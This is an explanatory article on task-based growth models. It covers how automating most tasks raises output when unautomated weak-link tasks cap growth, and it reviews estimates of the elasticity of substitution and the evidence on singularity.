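# Growth models in which unautomated tasks limit output

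## Tasks, complements and economic growth: the basic concepts

Task-based growth models describe production as a set of separate tasks, each of which people or machines can carry out. Economists use them to study how output, wages and the division of income change as machines take over more of the tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the approach to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne. Joseph Zeira brought it into growth theory in 1998, and economists have since applied it to artificial intelligence, which they usually treat as the latest stage of an automation process more than two centuries old.

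In many of these models, the tasks that machines cannot yet do eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) connect this result with an older argument by the economist William Baumol, and argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Whether it does depends largely on how far abundant output from one task can make up for scarce output from another.

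### Output, income shares and productivity

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output (Y) from its inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, labor (L) and capital (K). Capital includes machines, buildings and software. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labor and capital doubles output. If only capital increases, each additional unit adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine.

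In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that if a firm paid its workers less than that, another firm would gain by offering more. Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output. The labor share is the part that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that these shares averaged 0.65 and 0.35, respectively, in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023.

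The same shares serve as weights in measuring productivity. With a capital share of 0.35, a 1% rise in capital on its own raises output by about 0.35%. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting what the extra inputs contributed:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labor share × labor growth)

If output and capital both grow by 3% in a year and hours of work grow by 1%, capital accounts for 1.05 percentage points of the output growth and labor for 0.65, which leaves 1.3 points for TFP. In Jones and Tonetti's data, TFP growth averages 1.2% a year. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes better machines, more skilled work, better organization and anything else that raises output from given inputs.

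Capital differs from labor in a way that matters a great deal for growth: an economy can make more of it out of its own output. Each year people save and invest part of what they produce, while some of the existing capital wears out:

change in capital = (saving rate × output) − (depreciation rate × capital)

Higher output therefore leads to more saving, which adds capital and raises output again. Labor has no such feedback loop in these models, because the number of workers does not rise with output.

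### Tasks and automation

A task is a step in production, such as threshing grain or welding a car body, that labor can do and that capital can also do once a suitable machine exists. Automating a task means switching it from labor to capital. The automated share, β, is the fraction of all tasks that capital does.

Within a single task, the models generally treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes, so whichever costs less does all of the work. Suppose a machine rents for $200 a day and completes 10 units of a task, while a worker earns $60 a day and completes 2. A unit costs $20 by machine and $30 by hand, so the firm automates. If the daily wage were $30, a unit would cost only $15 by hand, and the firm would keep the worker. Which inventions firms use therefore depends partly on wages. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, focused mainly on the consequences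 for differences between countries. Inventions that save labor but require more capital spread only where productivity is already high, which widens the productivity gap.

### Zeira's model as a baseline

Aghion and colleagues reduce Zeira's model to a few lines. Output is a product of n tasks:

Y = A · X₁^a₁ · X₂^a₂ · … · Xₙ^aₙ

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i, the exponents a₁ to aₙ measure the importance of the tasks and sum to 1, and A is a level of technology common to all of them. A unit of a task takes one unit of labor before automation and one unit of capital afterwards. If firms divide their labor and capital among the tasks as productively as they can, the formula collapses, apart from a constant, to

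Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. In it α is also the capital share of income, however much capital the economy has.

Now let A grow at a steady rate g. Output per worker grows at g plus α times the growth of capital per worker. With a constant saving rate, capital ends up growing as fast as output, so the long-run growth rate must equal g plus α times itself. Solving for it gives

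growth of output per worker = g / (1 − α)

The division by 1 − α arises because higher output leads to more saving. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. The extra saving eventually raises capital by 1% too, which adds another α% to output, and so on in ever smaller rounds.

With three equally important tasks and g at 1% a year, an economy that has automated one task has α = 1/3 and grows at 1.5%. Automating a second task raises α to 2/3 and growth to 3%. The labor share halves, from 2/3 to 1/3, but wages then also grow at 3%. The effect on growth is much larger near full automation. At α = 0.95 the formula gives 20% a year, and at α = 1 it gives no finite rate.

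Automation continued throughout the 20th century, so by this logic both the capital share and the growth rate should have risen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, instead describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 list of long-run regularities, reproduced in Jones and Romer (2010), includes stable shares of national income for capital and labor. Nakamura and Zeira put the typical labor share at around 2/3 and note a decline in recent decades, but the share remains far from zero. They also concede that Zeira's original model implied a labor share that approaches zero in the long run, along with zero TFP growth. Aghion and colleagues' version allows TFP growth, because A can grow, but still implies that the labor share approaches zero.

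With Jones and Tonetti's averages for TFP growth (1.2%) and the capital share α (0.35), the growth formula gives about 1.8% a year, close to the historical trend. The weak point is the assumption that more automation raises α.

One way to keep the capital share from rising, which Aghion and colleagues credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is to assume that people invent new tasks for labor as fast as machines take over old ones, so that the automated share of tasks stays constant. Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks, and find that firms will adopt all of them only if tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. They point out that adding tasks could easily reduce output when tasks depend on one another, so they treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by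 hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-equipped tractor. With a fixed list, Jones and Tonetti, like Aghion and colleagues, explain why the capital share need not rise by the way spending shifts between tasks as some become cheap.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms shift from one task to another when relative prices change. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

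When a task becomes cheaper, its cost share, meaning its part of total spending, can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on σ. At σ = 1 the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, so each task keeps its cost share. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, and it explains why α in Zeira's model changes only when another task is automated. When σ is above 1, the quantity responds by more than the price fell, so the cheaper task's cost share grows. When σ is below 1, its cost share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the difference with consumer goods. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, and people spent a larger part of their incomes on food when it was scarce. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade goods, and people spent a larger part of their incomes on factory goods as these became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

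The elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero for left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs, and infinite for goods so alike that buyers take whichever is cheaper. Tasks with σ below 1 are complements. A weak link is a scarce or slowly improving task that holds back total output because the other tasks depend on it.

A CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines tasks with the same σ at every point. For two equally important tasks it is

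Y = [½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Each additional task adds a term to the bracket, and a technology level A can multiply the whole expression. Many papers write ρ for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, so ρ is negative when tasks are complements. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches Cobb-Douglas, which here is √(X₁X₂).

Suppose both tasks start at 1 unit, which makes output 1 whatever σ is. Machines then multiply the amount of task 1 while task 2 stays at 1. The table shows the resulting output, with task 1's share of spending in parentheses.

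| Units of task 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 4 | 2.25 (67%) | 2 (50%) | 1.6 (20%) |
| 100 | 30.25 (91%) | 10 (50%) | 1.98 (1%) |
| 10,000 | 2,550 (99%) | 100 (50%) | 2.00 (0.01%) |

At σ = 2, the abundant task, task 1, comes to dominate production, and output keeps rising almost in proportion to it. At σ = 1, output still rises without limit, but only with the square root of task 1. At σ = ½, the first fourfold increase in task 1 raises output substantially, but going from 100 units to 10,000 adds only about 1%, and output cannot exceed 2 while task 2 is fixed. At those quantities of task 1, nearly all spending goes to task 2.

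### Baumol's argument

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) reached a similar conclusion in a model without capital or automation. The model has a progressive sector, where output per hour of work grows at a constant rate, and a stagnant sector, where it does not grow at all. Baumol's extreme example of stagnant work is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor and which listeners don't want played faster. Because workers can change jobs, wages in the two sectors rise together, and the cost of the quintet relative to factory goods rises without limit. If people keep dividing their spending between the sectors in the same proportions, the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's. If they consume the two outputs in a fixed ratio, workers must move steadily into the stagnant sector, and total growth falls toward zero. With 2% productivity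 growth in the progressive sector and half of the workers initially in each sector, Baumol's equations give total growth of 1% a year at first, 0.54% after 50 years and 0.24% after a century, when 88% of workers are in the stagnant sector. The Baumol effect is this rise in the spending share of slowly improving activities as others become cheap, and the resulting drag on growth. The σ = ½ column of the table shows the effect. Aghion and colleagues made automation the reason some activities improve faster than others.

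### Balanced and explosive growth

Balanced growth means growth at a constant rate with stable capital and labor shares, which roughly describes the 20th-century record. When capital and labor are complements, accumulating capital alone cannot sustain this growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that technology must also make each worker more effective, as it has done in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Saving then lets capital grow as fast as effective labor, so output grows at the same rate as both and the shares stay constant.

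Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. In what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion, the growth rate increases without bound, but output remains finite at every date. This can happen if machines do every task in making goods while technology continues to improve. Output is then the level of technology, A, times the capital stock, K. Its growth rate is g, the growth rate of A, plus the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. If g is 1%, the saving rate is 20%, depreciation is 5%, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year, growth starts at 4%. After about 70 years, A has doubled and growth has reached 12%. After another 70 years, growth is 28%.

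In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This requires stronger feedback, in which each advance in technology speeds up the next. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level and starts at 2.5% a year, the first doubling takes 20 years. Growth has then reached 5%, so the second doubling takes 10 years. The third takes 5, and infinitely many doublings fit within 40 years. Aghion and colleagues show that their model can behave this way if machines take over every task in producing new ideas.

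No real economy can reach infinite output, and Trammell and Korinek add that basic physics rules out even steady exponential growth forever. They treat growth explosions as benchmarks that an economy might resemble until something such as land or energy runs short. Growth can still become much faster than it is today even if a resource is fixed. In their Cobb-Douglas example, land receives 5% of income and machines replace labor completely. Growth settles at a steady rate, but the capital share, α, rises from 33% to 95%, which makes growth more than ten times as fast as before under the formula g/(1−α).

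## Why output stays finite when most tasks cost nothing

In the earlier table, with σ at ½ and two equally important tasks, output could not exceed 2 no matter how much of task 1 the machines supplied. Every CES production function with σ below 1 has a similar cap, which can be calculated with a few lines of algebra. Jones and Tonetti use that algebra to estimate how much richer an economy would become if machines did all of its software work, or all of its cognitive work, at no cost. Their estimates are small, but they depend on an assumption about the people who used to do that work, and relaxing it makes some of the estimates many times larger.

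### How a task drops out of the sum

Sort all tasks into two groups: F, the tasks that machines will do for free, and R, the remaining tasks. After some rearranging, the CES function for the two groups is

1/Y^k = a/F^k + b/R^k, where k = (1 − σ)/σ

Here F and R also stand for the amounts produced in each group, and a and b are fixed weights. The exponent k is positive whenever σ is below 1. It equals 1 at σ = 0.5 and about 2.33 at σ = 0.3.

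As F grows, the term a/F^k shrinks toward zero, while b/R^k stays where it was. With an unlimited supply of F, only the second term remains, and output is

Y = R / b^(1/k)

This number is finite and proportional to R. If σ were above 1, k would be negative, so the F term and output would both grow without limit.

At σ = 0.5 the formula works like the average speed of a journey in two legs. Suppose a traveler spends an hour on a plane and an hour in a car. Even an instantaneous flight would only halve the travel time, and so double the average speed, because the drive would still take an hour.

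Jones and Tonetti illustrate the point with an unweighted sum, in which total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Total output equals that task's output if every other task is infinitely abundant, and is lower if the others are plentiful but finite.

### The gain from infinitely productive tasks

The weights a and b are hard to observe, but spending data can replace them. With competitive prices, each group's cost share in a CES function equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. If the F tasks account for a share s of total spending, the term a/F^k makes up a share s of 1/Y^k. Removing it leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Raising the result to the power −1/k gives Jones and Tonetti's formula:

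new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the calculated rise in GDP when machines become infinitely productive at either software or cognitive work. Cognitive work means anything a remote worker with a computer could do. The calculation uses a cost share of 2% of GDP for software and half of all labor income, or one third of GDP, for cognitive work.

| σ | Exponent σ/(1 − σ) | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
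|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report a gain of 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, but their formula gives 1.19, or a gain of 19%.

For small cost shares, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). In a May 2026 talk, Jones used the simpler rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP, and said infinite software would make the United States "just 2% richer". That rule holds only at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3 the gain is less than half as large, and as σ approaches 1 the exponent and the gain both go to infinity. The next section discusses which values of σ are realistic.

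The 2% for software is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software publishers and made up a little under 1.7% of GDP in 2021. Such industry figures leave out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Doubling the share to 4% would roughly double the gain, but only to about 4% at σ = 0.5.

At low σ, assuming infinite productivity instead of a large finite increase hardly affects the result. If the amount of cognitive work doubles while everything else stays the same, output at σ = 0.3 rises by 14%, about three quarters of the maximum gain, and a tenfold increase achieves nearly all of it. At σ = 0.75, output approaches the cap much more slowly. A tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 80% and a thousandfold increase by 192%, against a maximum of 238%.

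### Why cost shares matter and the number of tasks does not

Earlier work, including that of Aghion and colleagues, stated the result in terms of the fraction of tasks that become infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti point out that this fraction is hard to observe. It can also be a poor guide to the gain in output, which depends on those tasks' share of spending. Jones gives the example of a chain of 20 links, where making 17 of them infinitely strong can have modest effects. If each link is a task and all 20 cost the same, the 17 account for 85% of spending, and at σ = 0.3 output rises to 2.25 times its old level. If the 17 account for only 30% of spending, output rises by 17% at the same σ.

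A task can have a large cost share because production needs a lot of it or because it is hard to supply. Both factors raise the task's term in the CES sum, and therefore the gain from making the task free, but counting tasks does not measure either factor.

Estimates of how much work people can do from home show how much the two measures can differ. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* cites a study by the economists Dingel and Neiman, who found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages. In an economy where labor is the only input and σ is 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 59% with the share of jobs and 85% with the share of wages. For its own estimate, Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, counted 34% of them as remote, and took this as the initial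 share of remote work in production.

The formula uses the cost share from before automation, because a free task has a cost share of zero. That earlier share also reflects all the progress made up to that point. In the two-task example with σ = ½, making task 1 free doubles output at the start, but adds only 1% once machines have multiplied the task's quantity by 100.

The effect of a small improvement on output depends almost entirely on cost shares. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that many estimates of AI's effects rely on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that lets economists multiply the cost saving on each task by the task's share of spending and add up the results, without knowing the elasticity of substitution, σ. The paper warns that this may not be accurate enough when the gains are large. With cognitive work at one third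 of GDP, a 10% increase in its amount raises output by 3.0% at σ = 0.3 and by 3.2% at σ = 0.75. An infinite increase raises output by 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 238% at σ = 0.75.

### What happens if the freed workers move

Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes", so the amount of the remaining tasks, R, stays fixed. But a task with infinite productivity needs almost no workers. In their calculation, the people who used to do it add nothing more to output, as if they had all retired or become unemployed.

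A short derivation shows what changes if they move to the remaining tasks instead. Suppose labor is the only input and everyone earns the same wage. Tasks with a cost share of s then employ a share s of all workers, and the remaining tasks employ 1 − s. When everyone moves to the remaining tasks, their workforce grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so does R. Output under the cap is proportional to R, so the gain is

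(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

In the two-task example with σ = ½, output reaches 2 if the workers from task 1 stay idle. If they move to task 2, they double the amount of it that gets done, and output reaches 4. The next table shows output in both cases at σ = 0.3, as a multiple of the original output.

| Cost share made free | Freed workers add nothing | Freed workers all move |
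|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 1/2 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 9.97 |
| 95% | 3.61 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.20 | 720 |

Output stays finite in both columns. The difference between them is moderate when machines take over a third of the economy and enormous when they take over 95% of it, because 19 out of every 20 workers are then free to move to the remaining 5%.

Jones and Tonetti also use the larger exponent, though not in these examples. They find that automation raises labor productivity with (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)), where β is the automated share of tasks, because the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. Yet for an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, they give the gain as 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is the 3.61 in the table if all tasks cost the same. Letting workers move to the remaining tasks would multiply that gain by 20. Their simulations let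 firms reassign workers, so the restriction affects the simple examples and not their forecasts.

The higher figures assume that every displaced worker finds a job in the remaining tasks and immediately does it as well as the people already there. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. Given time, a former accountant could probably learn either of the first two, but very few could play professional sports at any wage. The calculation also leaves out any need for more classrooms or tools.

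If a fraction f of the freed workers move at full productivity, R grows by a factor of 1 + f × s/(1 − s). The result is the same if all of them move but are a fraction f as productive as the existing workers. For s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, moving half of the workers gives a multiple of 1.49, about midway between 1.19 with no movement and 1.78 with full movement. For s = 95%, moving a tenth of them raises the multiple from 3.6 to more than 10.

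Epoch AI published a case of this kind, with a remote share of 34%, a σ of 0.5 and half of the displaced remote workers moving to other tasks. US GDP roughly doubles when the number of remote workers, now mostly digital, rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The formula with partial movement gives a multiple of 1.9, compared with 1.5 if nobody moves and 2.3 if everybody does. Epoch AI treats a σ of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound and notes that output grows further when displaced workers take up non-remote tasks.

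Capital complicates the calculation for cognitive work, because displaced workers can move to other jobs but can't add to the stock of capital. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive labor, other labor and capital each receive about a third of GDP. If all the cognitive workers move, the labor available for the other tasks doubles, but the amount of capital stays the same. At σ = 0.3, output then rises to 1.48 times its old level. The 1.78 in the table requires 50% more of everything that the remaining tasks use, including capital.

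Over a longer period, people would build more capital, because its return would have risen. The model in Korinek and colleagues' paper, of which Jones is also an author, covers this case. If AI takes over a share m of labor payments at no cost, and capital expands until its rental price is back where it started, their exact solution reduces to

new output / old output = (1/(1 − m))^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponent is the same as before, but m is a share of labor income rather than GDP, because labor is now the only input in fixed supply. In the example, cognitive work makes up half of labor income, so output would rise to 2.69 times its old level at σ = 0.3 and four times at σ = 0.5. The 19% in the earlier table is therefore the low end of a wide range for the same technology and σ.

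In the main scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, displaced cognitive workers have to search for jobs, mostly in other occupations, and a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in the other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5% lower, which gives people a strong reason to switch. The model still probably makes switching look too easy, because anyone who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the full wage there. The paper lists this as a limitation, since displaced workers actually lose the value of their experience and specialized skills.

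Baqaee and Farhi (2019) reach a related conclusion about shocks to single industries in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They list how freely inputs can move as one of the features that Hulten's theorem misses and that matter greatly for large changes. In the supplement, they note that their simplest examples may suggest that extreme complementarity has outsized effects only when labor cannot move freely. The two formulas above show why movement matters so much at σ = 0, where tasks are like left and right shoes. Making a third of the economy free adds nothing to output if workers stay in their current tasks, and adds 50% if they move.

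Two published critiques of Jones and Tonetti do not raise this issue. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, comes closest by proposing to add digital workers, who could do the tasks that now depend on slow-growing human labor. That would increase R through a new kind of worker, while the derivation above increases it with people the economy already has. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) mainly disputes how long the remaining tasks will need people. It also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, but the formula does not support this. If energy were the scarce input, σ would still determine how much output rises when everything else becomes free. R could grow faster, however, because investment can add power plants but not people.

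### Why the cap is on the level of output

Both formulas compare output before and after automation, but the effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. A 19% gain spread over ten years adds about 1.8% a year, and a 78% gain adds about 6%. That contribution ends once the free tasks have dropped out of the sum.

Output is then proportional to R, so it grows as fast as the work done on the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations that people become 0.5% more productive each year at the tasks they still do. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth in output per person eventually falls to that rate, however good machines become at the other 95%. If the freed workers have all moved to the remaining tasks, growth slows to the same rate but at a much higher level of income.

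The transition to 95% could still bring decades of fast growth. If it took 50 years, the multiple of 3.6 would amount to 2.6% a year and the multiple of 72 to 8.9% a year, before counting any improvement in the remaining tasks. Much of the gain would come late. If workers move to the remaining tasks and σ is 0.3, making the first half of the economy free multiplies output by 2.7, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by about 10. This is the arithmetic behind Jones's argument that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

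## Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

In the example of free cognitive work, output is capped at 19% above today's GDP if σ is 0.3 and at 238% above if σ is 0.75. Economists cannot observe σ directly because no statistical agency records the prices and quantities of tasks. They mostly infer it from how firms change the amount of capital they use per worker when wages change, and sometimes from how firms divide work among occupations.

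### Why the capital–labor elasticity is an upper bound

The capital–labor elasticity is the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of capital. In a task model, higher wages raise capital per worker in two ways. They make tasks done by machines relatively cheap, so firms use more of those tasks. This effect alone would give an elasticity of exactly σ. Higher wages also make it profitable to automate more tasks, which adds capital and removes labor. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital–labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ.

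The difference can be large. Suppose σ is 0.3 and wages rise by 10% relative to the rental price of capital. With no new automation, capital per worker rises by about 3%. Now suppose firms also automate the tasks of 1% of their workers. Firms switch when a task costs the same either way, so the new machines cost as much as the workers they replace. With a labor share of 0.65 and a capital share of 0.35, this adds 1.9% to capital. Including the 1% fall in workers, capital per worker rises by about 5.9% in total. An economist who saw only the totals would report an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the true σ.

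An upper bound on σ rules out higher values but doesn't show which lower value is correct. If the bound is a capital–labor elasticity of 0.6, σ could be 0.5 or 0.1.

### Estimates from plants, industries and past studies

Even the capital–labor elasticity is hard to estimate, because technology changes at the same time as prices. According to figures in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025), capital in the US private sector grew 1.7% a year faster than labor between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew 0.9% a year faster than the rental price of capital. If prices caused the whole shift toward capital, the elasticity would be about 1.9. If the elasticity is 0.5, prices explain only 0.45 percentage points of the 1.7, and changes in technology, such as automation, explain the rest. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data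 on output, inputs and their prices cannot separate these two explanations without further assumptions.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compare US factories in different places. Machines cost roughly the same everywhere, but wages differ between local labor markets, and the differences last for decades. Using census data on more than 180,000 plants a year, they estimate how the ratio of capital costs to labor costs varies with the local wage among plants in the same industry. They find that a plant's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is between 0.3 and 0.5. High local wages might themselves reflect unusual technology, so they also repeat the estimate using only wage differences that come from an area's climate or from growth in its other industries, and the results barely change.

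For manufacturing as a whole, they find a higher elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on labor have to raise their prices more, and they lose customers to plants with more machines. In a simplified form, the elasticity for an industry is

industry elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × response of plant size to cost

where χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1 and the response of plant size about 2.9. With a plant elasticity of 0.44, the formula gives 0.69, close to the average of 0.68 that Oberfield and Raval report for that year. Their figure for all manufacturing fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. These estimates have the clearest source of price variation, but they cover factories, while much of the work that AI might take over happens in offices.

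Young uses growth rates for 61 US industries, including services. The best-fitting model gives a capital–labor elasticity of around 0.5. This estimate assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labor and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another, an assumption Young calls "heroic". Young's broader findings still hold when the assumption is relaxed, but that check takes the estimated elasticities as given, so it cannot confirm them.

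Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. However, less precise estimates tend to be larger, which suggests that researchers or journals discard many of the low ones. Correcting for this publication bias lowers the mean to 0.5. Relying on differences between industries instead of countries, and using information about the demand for capital as well as labor, lowers it further to 0.3. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.6.

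Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that judgments about the best method are subjective. In a separate review of 77 US studies, which Young cites, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke put plausible values of the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. The two groups disagree about how far the elasticity is below 1, but both reject the Cobb-Douglas case, in which it equals 1.

### Why the models use 0.3 or 0.5

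Jones and Tonetti choose σ = 0.3. They cite estimates of the capital–labor elasticity, including a mean of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues and higher figures from Young and from Oberfield and Raval, and argue that σ must be lower than this elasticity. The argument supports a low value but not 0.3 in particular, because σ should be below 0.3 if the true capital–labor elasticity is 0.3, and could be 0.5 if it is 0.6.

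Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, the value that Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed in a 2022 paper on wage inequality. That value comes from Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate for substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues apply it at a much finer level, to single performances of a task. In their model, a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are as hard to substitute for each other as two different tasks. Humlum's estimate provides little evidence about substitution at that level. Charles Jones is an author of this paper and the one that uses 0.3, so he has used both values within a single year.

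Korinek and colleagues also note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and cite a 2019 study by Burstein, Morales and Vogel as an example of work based on occupations. An elasticity above 1 between occupations does not necessarily mean that tasks are good substitutes. If accountants become expensive, a firm may give some of their work to clerks. Employment then shifts from accountants to clerks, but the firm still performs the same tasks in the same amounts. As with capital and labor, reassigning tasks raises the measured elasticity above σ.

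### The share of income paid to computers

Computers are a rare example of an input whose price fell enormously. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. If σ were above 1, the share of income going to the owners of computers should have grown as computing became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that this share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3% of income in the US private business sector, but has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1.

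The direction of the change fits their argument, but its size does not suggest that σ is 0.3. In a CES function, if computing becomes p times cheaper relative to everything else and computers keep doing the same tasks, the ratio of computers' income share to that of everything else falls by a factor of p^(1−σ). Starting from 4.3%, computers' share would fall to the following levels.

| Computing becomes cheaper by a factor of | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
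|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

At the rate Nordhaus reports, prices fall a hundredfold in only about six years. The actual share of 3.0% therefore implies either that σ is around 0.9 or that computers took over many more tasks, which raised their share while lower prices reduced it. Computers clearly gained new uses after 2000, which should have raised their share. Its decline therefore supports a σ below 1, but σ could be 0.3 or 0.8. The decline is also about half as large when measured from the 3.7% share before the dot-com boom.

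Jones and Tonetti's source covers information-processing equipment, so some of the decline in its income share could reflect a shift in spending from hardware to software. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) describe further problems in measuring the income earned by AI and software. A company that rents computing power from a cloud provider usually records the payment as a purchased service, which hides the company's use of capital. This distorts figures for single industries most, because the provider's servers still earn income that should appear in the national total. Official price indexes may also miss improvements in quality. If computing has become cheaper than they indicate, the same fall in the income share implies a σ closer to 1. Finally, firms often have to reorganize before they benefit from new technology, so income shares during the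 transition may understate how much firms will eventually substitute.

European data seem to conflict with a simple reading of the US computer share. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that information technology and intellectual property together have an elasticity of substitution with labor above 1, while traditional capital has one below 1. But these are again elasticities between capital and labor, which include the effect of further automation, so σ between tasks could still be below 1.

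### Nordhaus's tests for a growth singularity

Nordhaus uses income shares and other statistics to test whether the economy is approaching a singularity, his term for explosive growth driven by information technology. In his analysis, a singularity requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between information and the other inputs to production. Easy substitution between consumer goods could speed up growth but could not produce a singularity by itself.

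One of Nordhaus's simulations, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, keeps labor constant, makes capital 10% more productive each year through technology, and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same. Nordhaus then checks US data for six indicators of this process. According to the same post, his best estimates for four of the six have the opposite sign from what the singularity model predicts. He concludes that the singularity is not near.

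The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests every month and omits the others. The table gives the results as of July 1, 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result or reason for omission |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Omitted: current, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Rising productivity growth | Neutral |
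| Rising capital share | Strong evidence |
| Rising ratio of capital to output | Omitted: the ratio could fall if capital drives growth |
| Rising share of information capital | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| More productivity growth missing from official statistics | Omitted: no regular data |

The tracker has 12 indicators, including some that the lab added, such as interest rates and electricity generation. Two provide strong evidence, four provide mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Evidence is rated strong when an indicator's recent values are at or above the 95th percentile of simulations based on data through 2019 and centered on the indicator's 2010 level. That rating is less striking than it sounds, because a series can earn it by continuing an old upward trend. Both of the strong indicators,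 the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing such trends.

The capital share is also a weak test of σ. It rises if σ is above 1 and capital becomes abundant, but in a task model it can also rise when σ is 0.3 if firms automate quickly enough. The Stanford tracker leaves out the elasticity, on which Nordhaus's argument depends.

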